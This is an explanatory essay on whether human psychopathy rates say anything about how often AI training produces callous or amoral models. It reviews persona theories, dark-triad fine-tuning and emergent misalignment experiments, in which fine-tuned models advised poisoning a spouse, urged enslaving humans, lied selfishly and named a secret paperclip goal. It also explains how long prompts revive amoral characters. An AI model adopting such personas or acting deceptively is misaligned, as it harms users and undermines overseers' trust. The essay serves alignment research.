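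The commenters are right about how selection within a species works, but another of Cannell's remarks matters more for psychopathy. He says the mechanisms that keep people serving their genes will fail in many individuals, perhaps even most, and that this is irrelevant at the level of the species. A species of billions can survive having some psychopaths, but it might not survive a single failure in an AI far more powerful than everyone else. Having many descendants also doesn't prove kindness, as the example of Genghis Khan shows. Anyone who agrees with Pope that we can learn nothing about AI from evolution can't rely on Cannell's evolutionary argument for optimism either.

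### How individual people come to care

Pope and Alex Turner, another researcher who works on giving AIs good values, think we should study how a person comes to care about others within a single lifetime. Nearly every baby grows up to care about at least some other people. Whatever the evolutionary reasons for this, the brain must contain a learning process that brings it about, and engineers could study that process without repeating evolution.

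The process mostly succeeds. If psychopathy affects between 1.2% and 4.5% of adults, as the pooled estimates suggest, the great majority of people come to care about others to some extent. A very powerful AI would have to meet a higher standard, though. Critics of Turner and Pope point out that people have roughly equal power over each other, and that they treat animals much worse than they treat each other. But parents love their babies, who are completely at their mercy, and some people give up meat because they care about animals.

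Pope is also encouraged by how much people differ in kindness. Picking the kindest person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of selection, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no choices. If so little selection makes such a difference, deliberate engineering might achieve much more. This assumes that developers can tell how kind a system is, and Pope grants that they might have to select for something easier to measure instead.

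Byrnes partly agrees with Pope. Both focus on learning within a lifetime, and in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) Byrnes lists the analogy with evolution among his disagreements with Yudkowsky. But Byrnes thinks caring depends on special reward circuits, while Turner and Pope suspect it is more robust. People born blind presumably get no use from any inborn circuit that rewards the sight of a smile, yet they seem to care about others as much as anyone. So caring can survive the loss of some of the signals that normally help produce it.

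Psychopathy suggests that it can't survive every such loss. Psychopaths also learn during a lifetime, often alongside siblings and classmates who do come to care about others. If human lives are good evidence about how minds acquire their motives, psychopaths' lives are part of that evidence, and Pope's case against using evolution as evidence doesn't exclude them. To break the comparison, one would also have to argue that language models learn from people in a way that no person does.

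### The argument from imitation

Byrnes makes that argument himself to explain why he worries less about today's chatbots than about future AIs. When the next letter in a training text is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same context. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says that nothing like it happens in a brain. A child who often hears her father say "spoon" learns to expect the sound. To say the word herself, she has to send commands to her lips and larynx, and there is no simple way to translate the sound into those commands.

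According to Byrnes, people imitate each other only when they want to, consciously or not. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model imitates both people, because its imitation doesn't depend on wanting to.

A child therefore needs some motive for copying kind people, such as the Approval Reward that Byrnes proposes. Without one, a child who watches others learns only facts. Byrnes imagines seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream. A person with no social drives would learn what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but would have no desire to join the queue unless they wanted ice cream too. Similarly, a psychopath might watch kind people for decades and learn only how kindness works. A language model that reads about the same people picks up their conduct without needing a motive to copy them.

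Suppose 95 out of 100 authors who begin a letter in a friendly way stay friendly to the end. A model that predicts such letters perfectly will also stay friendly 95% of the time, because the software picks each token according to the model's probabilities. Byrnes thinks friendliness in internet text is rarely the first stage of a betrayal. When developers later reward friendly answers, they remove much of the rude or incoherent output, but they can't distinguish lasting friendliness from the kind that would end in betrayal, because the two look the same at the time. The ratio between them therefore stays roughly as it was in the text. For this reason, he thinks it is fair to interpret a chatbot's friendliness much as one would a person's, at least if developers haven't since trained it heavily to complete tasks by any means that work.

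This only helps if most of what a model does comes from imitation. Byrnes estimates that when a language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that people would do the same in a similar situation. He illustrates this with partly invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof. The model's chance of writing a correct proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on judgements of which answers are better, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In bits, pretraining contributes log₂(10⁴⁷), or about 156, and later training contributes log₂(300), or about 8. By this measure, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement.

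But 8 bits are enough to pick one person out of 300, and if the prevalence of psychopathy is 1.2%, about one person in 83 is a psychopath. So if later training favoured ruthless characters as strongly as it favours correct proofs in this example, it could make such a character dominant without teaching the model anything new.

In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described another way AI training differs from evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't adopt it as a goal. A pretrained model already has human concepts such as goodness when post-training begins, so it can adopt them as motives, though it may not. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will still have some alien motives. He also warns that human-like characters could be good or bad, partly because an AI's situation would be very disturbing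 for a human.

### Predicting kind people without being kind

Even if Soares and Yudkowsky are right that predicting feelings doesn't require having them, we could still expect a model to act kindly. A detective who predicts a murderer's next move doesn't commit the murder, because she has her own aims and decides what to do with the prediction. A model fresh from pretraining doesn't make that separate decision, because its predictions directly determine what it writes. If it predicts well, it will behave like the people it is predicting, whatever goes on inside it.

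But predicting text well may take more ability than imitating it well. Suppose a web page gives a very long number, followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. The author only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but to predict them accurately, a model has to find them from the product, which is far harder. Yudkowsky has argued along these lines that training pushes models towards abilities that the authors never had. Those abilities needn't come with the authors' motives. Byrnes links to this argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* and calls it even more pessimistic than his own view. He still thinks imitation is the right starting point for explaining what today's models can do.

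He has doubts about how closely models imitate people. A model may respond to an unfamiliar situation in a way that few people would, as when an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats. Also, much of the training text is fiction or raw data, so even a model that predicted it perfectly would not behave exactly like the people who wrote it.

Any kindness a pretrained model shows also belongs to the character it is portraying, and will last only if post-training reliably brings out kind characters. Reinforcement learning at that stage could also reintroduce separate aims like a detective's, by teaching the model to use its knowledge of people to get something else.

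### Dependence on the data

The argument from imitation implies that a model's good motives depend on the quality of its data and of the training that follows. Experiments that vary the pretraining text support this. Amoral people wrote some of that text, and a model could imitate them too. Pope accepts this risk. He worries more about AIs that refine their own training data than about AIs that improve the algorithms, because he thinks data affects values much more.

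Training a model to do something makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. Pope considers this direct effect manageable, but he is less sure what will happen if each new model learns from the output of the last. He takes some comfort from the enormous variety of internet text, arguing that if a small part of it could easily ruin a model, today's safety methods wouldn't work. Mowshowitz replies that these methods have only been shown to work at current levels of ability.

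Byrnes thinks human text is the only thing that makes lasting friendliness more common than treacherous friendliness. An AI that never learned by imitation would start without this advantage, and a language model could lose it as other training shaped more of its behaviour. Someone who trusts a chatbot because it learned from human text can't give the same reason for trusting a successor trained mainly on rewards or machine-written text.

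## The view that human text carries its own share of amoral characters

The argument from imitation is reassuring because most of the people a language model imitates care about others. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, focuses on those who don't. He reasons that a couple of percent of people are psychopaths, so psychopaths probably wrote about 2% of the training text, and fictional villains add more amoral characters to it. This is inference (c), in which the rate of psychopathy among humans matters as a property of the training data.

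### From authors to conduct

In *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, Dearnaley compares a pretrained model to a magic stage that has no goals of its own. Given the first lines of a play, the stage produces mechanical dolls that act out the rest. The dolls behave like the people and fictional characters in the training text, including their bad habits. They don't need to be clever enough to invent deceit, because the text is full of it. Dearnaley adds that psychopaths tend to be very skilled manipulators, so later training that rewards whatever pleases a scorer has many manipulative techniques it can reinforce.

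Dearnaley worries that a capable enough model will notice signs of psychopathy that most human readers miss in the writing of psychopaths who pass for normal. Pretraining does favour learning any pattern that helps predict the next word, however faint, but he offers no evidence that their writing contains such signs, and it may not.

Psychopaths' share of the text may also differ from their share of its authors, especially after developers filter what they collect. Fiction further weakens the link between how many authors are psychopaths and how much of the text is callous, because a kind crime novelist may write more callous dialogue than a psychopath who writes technical manuals.

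Nor is a share of text the probability that a model will behave badly. That probability depends on which characters the model portrays in a given situation and on how each of them behaves there:

P(bad reply) = Σ P(*c*) × P(bad reply|*c*)

The sum runs over all the characters *c* that the model might portray. Suppose, for illustration, that an amoral character appears 2% of the time and gives a harmful reply in 5% of those cases, because it has nothing to gain from harm in most requests. This character produces harmful replies in 0.1% of all conversations. If the other 98% of characters give a harmful reply only 0.5% of the time, they account for another 0.49%, nearly five times as much.

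Dearnaley would probably not object, because he considers ordinary people the larger problem. In *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, he argues that evolution made us self-interested, so people form alliances but are never truly aligned with each other. Employers and employees, for example, act as if they had each other's interests at heart until the employee resigns or the employer announces layoffs. A model can therefore learn greed, laziness and the pursuit of power from normal authors. The closest he finds to real alignment among humans is a grandmother's love. He proposes adding perhaps a trillion tokens of machine-written text to the training data, in which AIs want only what is good for people.

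This argument confuses why a motive evolved with what the motive is. Parental love may exist because it helped genes spread, but a parent can still want a child to be happy for the child's own sake. A model that imitates parents would learn from what they do and write, not from the evolutionary explanation. Dearnaley's appeal to the history of autocrats is stronger, since many people behave worse when nobody can stop them.

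### How a model arrives at a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, give the most detailed account of how characters in the training text shape a model's behavior. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a pretrained model can portray, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond to the request as the example does. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

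The strictest form of this account treats each training example, and each line of a conversation, as evidence about who is speaking. Bayes' rule, which Pope used in his reply to Mowshowitz, multiplies the odds that the speaker is an amoral character by how many times more likely the evidence is if the speaker is amoral than if not.

As an invented example, suppose that 2% of the characters a model might portray are amoral, which makes the odds 2 to 98, or about 0.02. If the model is then given a context that is 50 times as likely with an amoral character as with other characters, such as the opening of a swindler's memoir, the odds rise to about 1 and the probability of an amoral character to about 50%. If the context is instead 20 times less likely with an amoral character, the odds fall to about 0.001 and the probability to 0.1%.

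The table repeats the calculation for other starting rates.

| Starting rate | Evidence 20 times less likely if amoral | Evidence 50 times likelier | Evidence 10,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 34% | 99.0% |
| 2% | 0.10% | 51% | 99.5% |
| 4% | 0.21% | 68% | 99.8% |

The starting rate matters when the evidence is moderate, but strong evidence in either direction can outweigh it. Whether psychopaths make up 1% or 4% of authors would then matter much less than what the developers and the user have since told the model.

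A model's behavior is evidence of its character only if a decent character and a deceptive one would behave differently. Dearnaley imagines a car salesman who introduces himself as Honest Joe. The customer learns almost nothing from the name, because a dishonest salesman would use it too. Post-training on polite answers has the same weakness. If a decent character gives a polite answer 99% of the time and a covert swindler does so 98% of the time, then even 100 independent polite answers lower the probability of a swindler only from 2% to 0.7%. For this reason, Byrnes has doubts about rewarding friendly answers.

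The same rule explains why a well-behaved model can still be prompted to behave badly. Dearnaley argues that post-training makes some characters rarer but doesn't delete them, so a long enough prompt can bring them back. If an amoral character started with a probability of 2% and each sentence of a prompt doubled its odds, it would be more likely than not after six sentences. Starting from one in a million, it would take 20. Developers can also weaken the effect of each sentence by training the model to refuse such prompts.

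Marks and colleagues think the strict version goes somewhat too far, because post-training also creates some internal features that the pretrained model lacked. Their account raises another difficulty for the 2% figure. One of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, so it may draw less on human psychopaths than on fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. The proportion of psychopaths among human authors is little guide to how many fictional machines are villains. When the researchers began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Nothing in its training would plausibly have rewarded that answer, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. *Alignment Pretraining* provides further evidence, since its models behaved worse after training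 on text about misbehaving AIs.

### Personality tests for machines

In 2024, a participant in an AI safety course tried to measure psychopathy directly in nine models by giving them a 26-item questionnaire written for people. With no special instructions, the models averaged between 1.5 and 2 on a five-point scale, well within the normal human range. The participant then assigned the models personas, such as a banker named James. Across models, hedge fund manager personas tended to score highest and community organiser personas lowest. Newer models have since replaced all nine, but the reasons for distrusting such scores still apply.

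Psychologists trust a questionnaire when studies have linked people's answers to their behavior. That link may not hold for a language model, which may have been trained on both the questionnaire and many descriptions of how psychopaths would answer it. A model playing a hedge fund manager can answer like one from a film, and its score then measures a stereotype. Models also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, and reversing the scale in the 2024 experiment changed 30% of the responses. Some items, such as "I am often bored", make little sense for a machine.

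Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, used questionnaires to train models as well as test them. The Dark Triad consists of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which here means a readiness to manipulate people strategically. For each trait, the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) to give the most extreme questionnaire answers. The Machiavellianism dataset had only 36 items, the narcissism one 40 and the psychopathy one 64, although OpenAI's usage rules excluded 20 of the psychopathy items for its models. The researchers fine-tuned each of seven models in eight ways, four towards the dark traits and four away from them, producing 56 fine-tuned models.

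The researchers then tested each model on a different questionnaire, on moral dilemmas and on short scenarios in which lying would pay. The results for the models trained towards psychopathy were as follows:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After psychopathic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Machiavellianism score (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.96 |
| Endorsing harm that no major moral theory would justify | 22% | 50% |
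| Selfish lies, out of three opportunities | 1.03 | 1.53 |

The opposite training lowered the scores. Lulla and colleagues also gave similar tests to 318 people, and they see the same patterns in the people and the models. For example, after psychopathic training, their models could understand other people's feelings about as well as before, but their scores for pleasure in others' pain shifted sharply in the callous direction.

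The experiment shows that a model needs little training to answer like a callous person, but it is weaker evidence that models contain distinct human personality disorders. Machiavellian training raised the psychopathy score to 3.86, more than psychopathic training did, so the models seem to have learned something closer to general nastiness. They had also learned to agree with callous statements on one questionnaire, so agreeing with such statements on another shows little generalization. The dilemmas and lies are better tests, but there too the models only chose between written options. Fine-tuning had also made the models so prone to short answers that they were not much use for anything else.

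### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues accidentally found a more surprising result. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* reports that the resulting model wrote that AIs should enslave humans and advised a user who had had enough of their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

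They also ran a control experiment, which Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, considers essential to understanding the effect. When the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. On the persona account, this is because someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who supplies one for a lesson is just being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

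Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, explained in an interview with Qureshi (2026) why a model might become bad in general instead of only when coding. He said that an assistant that is kind and honest about everything except Python would have a very weird personality, and that hardly anyone like that appears in the pretraining text. Characters who are bad in many ways are much more common. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues similarly argue that the broad solution is easier for the training algorithm to reach than the narrow one. Evans says his team still has no full explanation.

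In another experiment, Evans and his colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer. Each fact fits many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. The model began to give Hitler's name as its own and to express his politics, which the researchers had carefully left out of the training data. Hitler wrote very little of the text in any training set, so this is an extreme case of evidence outweighing a low base rate. If the facts were independent and each made Hitler just 1.3 times likelier, 90 of them would multiply the odds by about 18 billion.

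None of this shows that the bad character comes from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for its source in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17 to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features to identify the ones that fine-tuning had strengthened. Some of these features responded to manipulation, sarcasm or requests for an "evil" AI. When the researchers artificially turned up a single feature in a well-behaved model, as many as 62% of its answers were misaligned.

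The researchers then searched a million web pages for the text that activated these features most. They found descriptions of villains on fan sites, stories of domination and abuse, and scornful opinion posts. This supports the part of Dearnaley's claim about villains, but it doesn't test the part about covert psychopaths, because a search for the most strongly activating pages would probably miss pages by people who write like everyone else.

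In the last step of the experiment, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on cleaned-up versions of these human-written pages. Misaligned answers stayed below 5%, and the higher rates came with a lot of incoherent text. The effect was larger when they used questions and answers that another AI had written from the same pages. Training on these made up to 10.4% of one model's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the AI had worked from random pages. So villainous content matters, but training on the pages themselves isn't enough to make an assistant act like a villain. One interpretation is that the model already learned the character in pretraining, and the questions and answers train it to play that character as the assistant. The experiment can't show which pages originally taught the models about villains, because their real training data is secret and the million pages were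 only a substitute.

Nadaf has stronger evidence that the character exists before fine-tuning. He had a 14-billion-parameter model process the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the words were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Removing this difference throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the model without that fine-tuning raised them to as much as 45.4%. But the removal wasn't very selective, because it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. The model had also already been through post-training, so the character may not come straight from human text. Betley's control didn't replicate in this model's free answers either, because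 the security-course version of the code led to at least as much misalignment as the undisclosed version.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they compared how a model internally represents a question with how it represents the fine-tuning data. The more similar the two were, the more evil the model's answer was after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models simply told to be evil showed no such pattern. Changing the format, by recasting advice as code or code as advice, also cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts how well aligned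 its answers are afterwards.

These results count against a wholesale change of personality, but a model could still take on a different character in some situations. Evans describes a dataset of recipes in which only the fish and seafood dishes were poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the resulting model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. Distance from the training data can explain why the bad answers are mostly about the sea, but not why poisoned recipes should lead to theft. The theft is easier to understand if the model has learned something about the kind of person who would write such recipes. This means that an amoral character has no single base rate, even within one model.

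### Characters and settled motives

A critic can accept all these experiments and still deny that a character who is easy to summon reveals what the model itself is disposed to do, just as an actor can play Iago without wanting to ruin anyone. This is a good objection to the questionnaires of 2024, because the hedge fund manager disappeared at the end of each conversation. It is less convincing against emergent misalignment, where the change is in the weights and persists across conversations without anyone asking for a villain. Even then, the disposition is less consistent than anything psychologists call a personality. Even on questions chosen to reveal the problem, 80% of the answers from the model trained on insecure code were not clearly misaligned.

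The objection also applies to the helpful Assistant, who is a character too. If portraying a villain tells us nothing about a model's real motives, neither does portraying a kind assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what might lie behind these characters. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no aims of its own. They are unsure which is closer to the truth. Evans guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in current models comes from personas, though he thinks some motivation to earn reward may exist outside them.

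One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that post-training affects more than what the model writes as the Assistant. The researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads meant calculating a probability with dice, which the model prefers, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, which it avoids. The researchers stopped just before the result and let the model continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model it was built from typically gave each side about an even chance. The post-trained model may have taken on the Assistant's preferences as its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to every character it portrays, including the user.

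Dearnaley thinks it is easier to get a model to portray a good character than to keep that character good over another 100,000 tokens of conversation, since any of those tokens might make a different character more likely.

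## Whether a rate among people says anything about a rate among AI systems

Inference (b) uses the rate of psychopathy among people, about 1.2% when measured with the PCL-R or its short version, as a guide to how often AI training will go wrong. This inference holds only if whatever makes some people callous has a counterpart in AI training.

### What heritability measures

Much of the evidence about people comes from twins. Researchers usually summarise it as a heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences. It is a ratio of two variances, and a variance measures how widely scores spread around their average:

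*h*² = variance that goes with genetic differences / total variance of the trait

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually share a home too. Let *c*² be the part of the variance that comes from surroundings that make twins more alike. The correlation between identical twins should then be *h*² + *c*², and the correlation between fraternal twins ½*h*² + *c*². Subtracting one from the other removes *c*² and leaves half of *h*², so the heritability is twice the difference:

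*h*² = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

With correlations of 0.6 and 0.3, the heritability is 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is the "non-shared environment", which covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including luck and rating errors. The formula assumes that genetic effects simply add up, and that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, the formula overstates the role of genes.

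A heritability of 0.6 means that genetic differences account for 60% of the variation in callousness among the children studied, not that genes cause 60% of any one child's callousness. In a population of clones there are no genetic differences, so the heritability of every trait is zero, although the clones still need genes to grow a brain. If children differed genetically but all had the same experiences, heritability would rise towards 1, even though genes had no more effect than before.

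Heritability also doesn't measure how common a trait is. If every child became one point more callous, both variances and the heritability would stay the same, but more children would pass any fixed cut-off. So twin studies, which can help explain why one person is more callous than another, can't explain why the rate is 1.2% rather than 12%.

### What twins and adopted children show

Most twin studies of children measure callous-unemotional traits, the childhood counterpart of an adult psychopath's lack of feeling. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) followed twins in England and Wales from age 7 to 16. At age 7, the traits correlated at 0.65 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins, which again gives a heritability of 0.6.

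Other estimates vary a great deal. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* (Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues, 2016) used Swedish preschool teachers' ratings of their pupils. *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) analysed a group of twins from poorer American neighbourhoods and a much larger British group. *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences* (Dotterer, Vazquez and colleagues, 2023) used Finnish adults' ratings of their own psychopathic traits.

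| Twins | Age | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,189 in Sweden | 5 | 25% | 48% | 27% |
| 1,196 in the United States | 6–11 | 51% | none found | 49% |
| 13,486 in England and Wales | 7 | 59% | 7% | 34% |
| 8,958 pairs in England and Wales | 7–16 | 76.5% | about 2% | 21.7% |
| 1,842 in Finland | 18–49 | 28–36% | 0–7% | most of the rest |

The highest figure, 76.5%, is for a child's underlying level across four assessments. Using four assessments filters out much of the noise in any single rating, which would otherwise count as non-shared environment. The two British rows come from the same research project, so they are not independent evidence.

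The causes could be different for psychopaths, who are at the far end of the scale. An early study by Essi Viding and colleagues, summarised by Tuvblad and colleagues, looked only at 7-year-olds with high scores and found a heritability of 67%. That is close to the estimates for children in general, so there is no sign that extreme callousness has entirely separate causes.

Callousness isn't fixed at birth either. In the study by Takahashi and colleagues, children's scores at 7 and at 16 had a correlation of only 0.31. Genes explained 43.6% of the differences in how children's scores rose or fell over time, and these genetic influences were mostly different from those that set the starting level.

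Tomlinson and colleagues found that the balance of causes of callousness also depends on anxiety, so a single heritability estimate leaves out a lot of variation. In both samples, the non-shared environment had more influence among more anxious children. The estimates from their simpler model of the British twins imply that genes account for about 87% of the variance among the least anxious children and only 22% at the top of the anxiety scale, which presumably few children reach. The fall in genetic influence is less certain than the rise in non-shared environmental influence, because it reversed when the model also let the effect of the shared environment vary.

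Adoption studies separate genes from upbringing more directly. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) describes a study of 561 adoptive families in which children were more callous at 27 months if their biological mothers had reported antisocial behaviour, even though the children had no contact with those mothers. Praise and encouragement from the adoptive mother weakened this effect.

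Another method compares identical twins whose parents treat them differently, since genes can't explain a difference between them. Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018), in *Parenting Is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, studied 227 such pairs. The twin who received harsher or less warm treatment tended to be more callous. Alexandra Burt, one of the researchers, told MSUToday that this "convincingly shows" that parenting matters, not just genes.

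The evidence is less convincing about whether harsh parenting causes callousness, because a callous child may provoke harsh treatment. Dotterer and colleagues cite a study of identical twins in which differences in harsh discipline at age 7 didn't predict differences in callousness at 12 once the researchers accounted for the children's earlier callousness. *Reciprocal Effects Between Negative Parenting and Children's Callous-Unemotional Traits* covers 9,260 twin pairs and reports only small effects in either direction. In *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, harsh parenting was still associated with callousness in teenagers, but the link with warmth was weaker.

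Dotterer and colleagues found that Finnish adults who remembered worse parenting were more manipulative, erratic and antisocial, but hardly more callous, and callousness is the trait that matters for the comparison with AI. The adults' memories may be unreliable, though.

*The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults* (Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues, 2026) tested common genetic variants across the genome in up to 10,558 people, many of whom had mood disorders. No single variant reached statistical significance, but together they explained 12 to 14% of the variation in psychopathy scores. That is well below the 28 to 36% for the Finnish twins, who also rated themselves. Rare variants that this method misses could account for part of the gap, or the twin method may overestimate the genetic contribution.

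*Genome-wide association study of antisocial personality disorder diagnostic criteria* found one significant variant in 3,217 people with alcohol dependence. Its *p*-value of 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ was just below the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The diagnosis is also based mostly on rule-breaking, and Tubbs and colleagues put the genetic correlation between psychopathy and antisocial behaviour at only 0.54, so a variant associated with one may not be associated with the other.

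Callousness in people therefore seems to come from many small genetic differences combined with experiences that vary even between twins in the same home. The proportion of people who score above a cut-off for callousness depends on how widely those genes and experiences vary in the population. An AI company would have no reason to expect the same proportion among its models unless they varied in the same way.

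### Why callous people still exist

The twin studies don't explain why natural selection hasn't removed the genetic differences that make people callous. If those differences persist because callousness can help people survive and reproduce, the percentage of people who are psychopaths isn't a failure rate.

The psychologist Linda Mealey developed this idea in 1995, arguing that some people carry genes for a strategy of exploiting others that succeeds only while it is rare. When almost everyone cooperates, a cheat finds plenty of trusting partners. As cheats multiply, people become more suspicious and cheats meet each other more often. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. It maintains two kinds of male in the bluegill sunfish, where large males put energy into growing and raising young, while smaller "sneaker" males mate quickly and leave.

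A simple model shows how this could fix the rate. Let *p* be the share of exploiters, and suppose that their advantage over cooperators, in number of surviving children, is *g* − *kp*. Here *g* is the advantage of being the only exploiter, and *k* is how fast that advantage shrinks as others join in. Exploiters become more common while the advantage is positive and less common when it is negative, so their share settles at

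*p* = *g* / *k*

If *g* is 0.1 and *k* is 5, the share is 2%. If people get twice as good at spotting cheats, *k* doubles and the share falls to 1%. These people are no more failures of evolution than sneaker males are failed large males. The percentage depends on how much people gain by cheating and how vigilant everyone else is, not on how reliably a process instils kindness.

Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021) tested this view in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* by looking at handedness. Problems in early brain development make left- or mixed-handedness somewhat more likely, and it is also more common in people with schizophrenia. If psychopathy were a disorder of brain development, psychopaths should be right-handed less often than other people. The researchers pooled 16 studies and found no difference in the general public, among offenders or among psychiatric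 patients. Among offenders, those who scored high on manipulation and lack of feeling tended to be right-handed slightly more often, while those who scored high on impulsive and antisocial behaviour tended to be right-handed less often.

Handedness is a crude measure, as the researchers acknowledge, and a disorder needn't affect it. But other findings support the same conclusion. Pullman and colleagues cite studies in which psychopathic offenders had fewer birth complications and more symmetrical bodies than other offenders, and in which people with higher psychopathy scores had more children. Ene and colleagues add that psychopaths cooperate less in experimental games and are good at appearing sincere when they lie.

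*Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder* (Krupp, Sewall and colleagues, 2013) defends an earlier finding that more psychopathic offenders were less violent towards their relatives, as one would expect if natural selection had shaped their violence. Critics disputed this interpretation. Psychopathic offenders also commit more robberies, and people seldom rob their relatives, so their choice of crime might explain the pattern.

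The rarity of psychopaths is weaker support, because any account of a rare trait predicts that it will be rare. The continuum that Guay and colleagues found also counts against Mealey's theory, which seems to require two distinct kinds of people. Ene and colleagues note that there is little evidence for fixed cheating types in highly social species. Even supporters such as Pullman and colleagues say that extreme psychopathy is almost certainly dysfunctional, since any adaptation can go too far, as when a bone is too dense. Their argument is about the average person with psychopathic traits, whereas the 1.2% figure is for extreme cases.

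*Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (2026) proposes that psychopathic actions, rather than psychopathic individuals, stay rare within a general culture of cooperation. The overall rate of exploitation is the same whether 2% of people always exploit others or everyone does so 2% of the time, but the first case requires identifying the exploiters, while the second requires watching everyone.

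Harmful mutations are another possible explanation. New mutations keep appearing, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If a harmful variant arises by mutation with probability *u* per generation, and a single copy reduces its carriers' number of children by a fraction *s*, its frequency settles at about *u*/*s*. With *u* at 1 in 100,000 and *s* at 1%, that is 0.1%, and thousands of genes could contribute. Tubbs and colleagues found that genetic influences on psychopathy overlap with those on psychiatric disorders, poor health, worse cognitive performance and less education, which suggests that psychopathy isn't a healthy alternative strategy. But they didn't examine how many children their participants had, and many of the participants already had mood disorders.

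This explanation comes closest to the idea behind inference (b), that a process meant to produce caring people sometimes fails. But the percentage still depends on how often DNA mutates and how quickly natural selection removes those mutations, and AI training involves neither.

Life-history theory gives the environment a larger role. On this account, people who have a harsh and unpredictable childhood prepare for a short and dangerous life by taking risks and seeking partners early instead of committing to long relationships. Ene and colleagues cite studies that link adult psychopathy to growing up in a poor neighbourhood or with a parent who had a criminal record. Tomlinson's anxious children also fit this account, although her team did not measure trauma. Pullman and colleagues are sceptical, because a bad family environment predicts misconduct in most children but not in very callous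 ones, who misbehave either way. Some biologists also doubt that a theory about differences between species can explain differences between people.

If the life-history account is right, the percentage of people who are psychopaths depends partly on how many children grow up in harsh conditions.

Researchers haven't settled which of the three explanations is right, and more than one could be partly true. But in all three, the human rate depends on something specific to people: the balance between cheats and cooperators, mutations in DNA, or the harshness of childhood. So whichever is right, we can't infer the rate among AI systems from the human rate.

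### One model, many copies

A language model has no genome or childhood, but either its random starting weights or the order of its training text could lead two otherwise identical training runs to different results. This variation is a bit like the non-shared environment, which makes identical twins differ for reasons nobody can fully trace. But a company usually trains a model once and runs many copies of it, so its users' chatbots are more like the population of clones.

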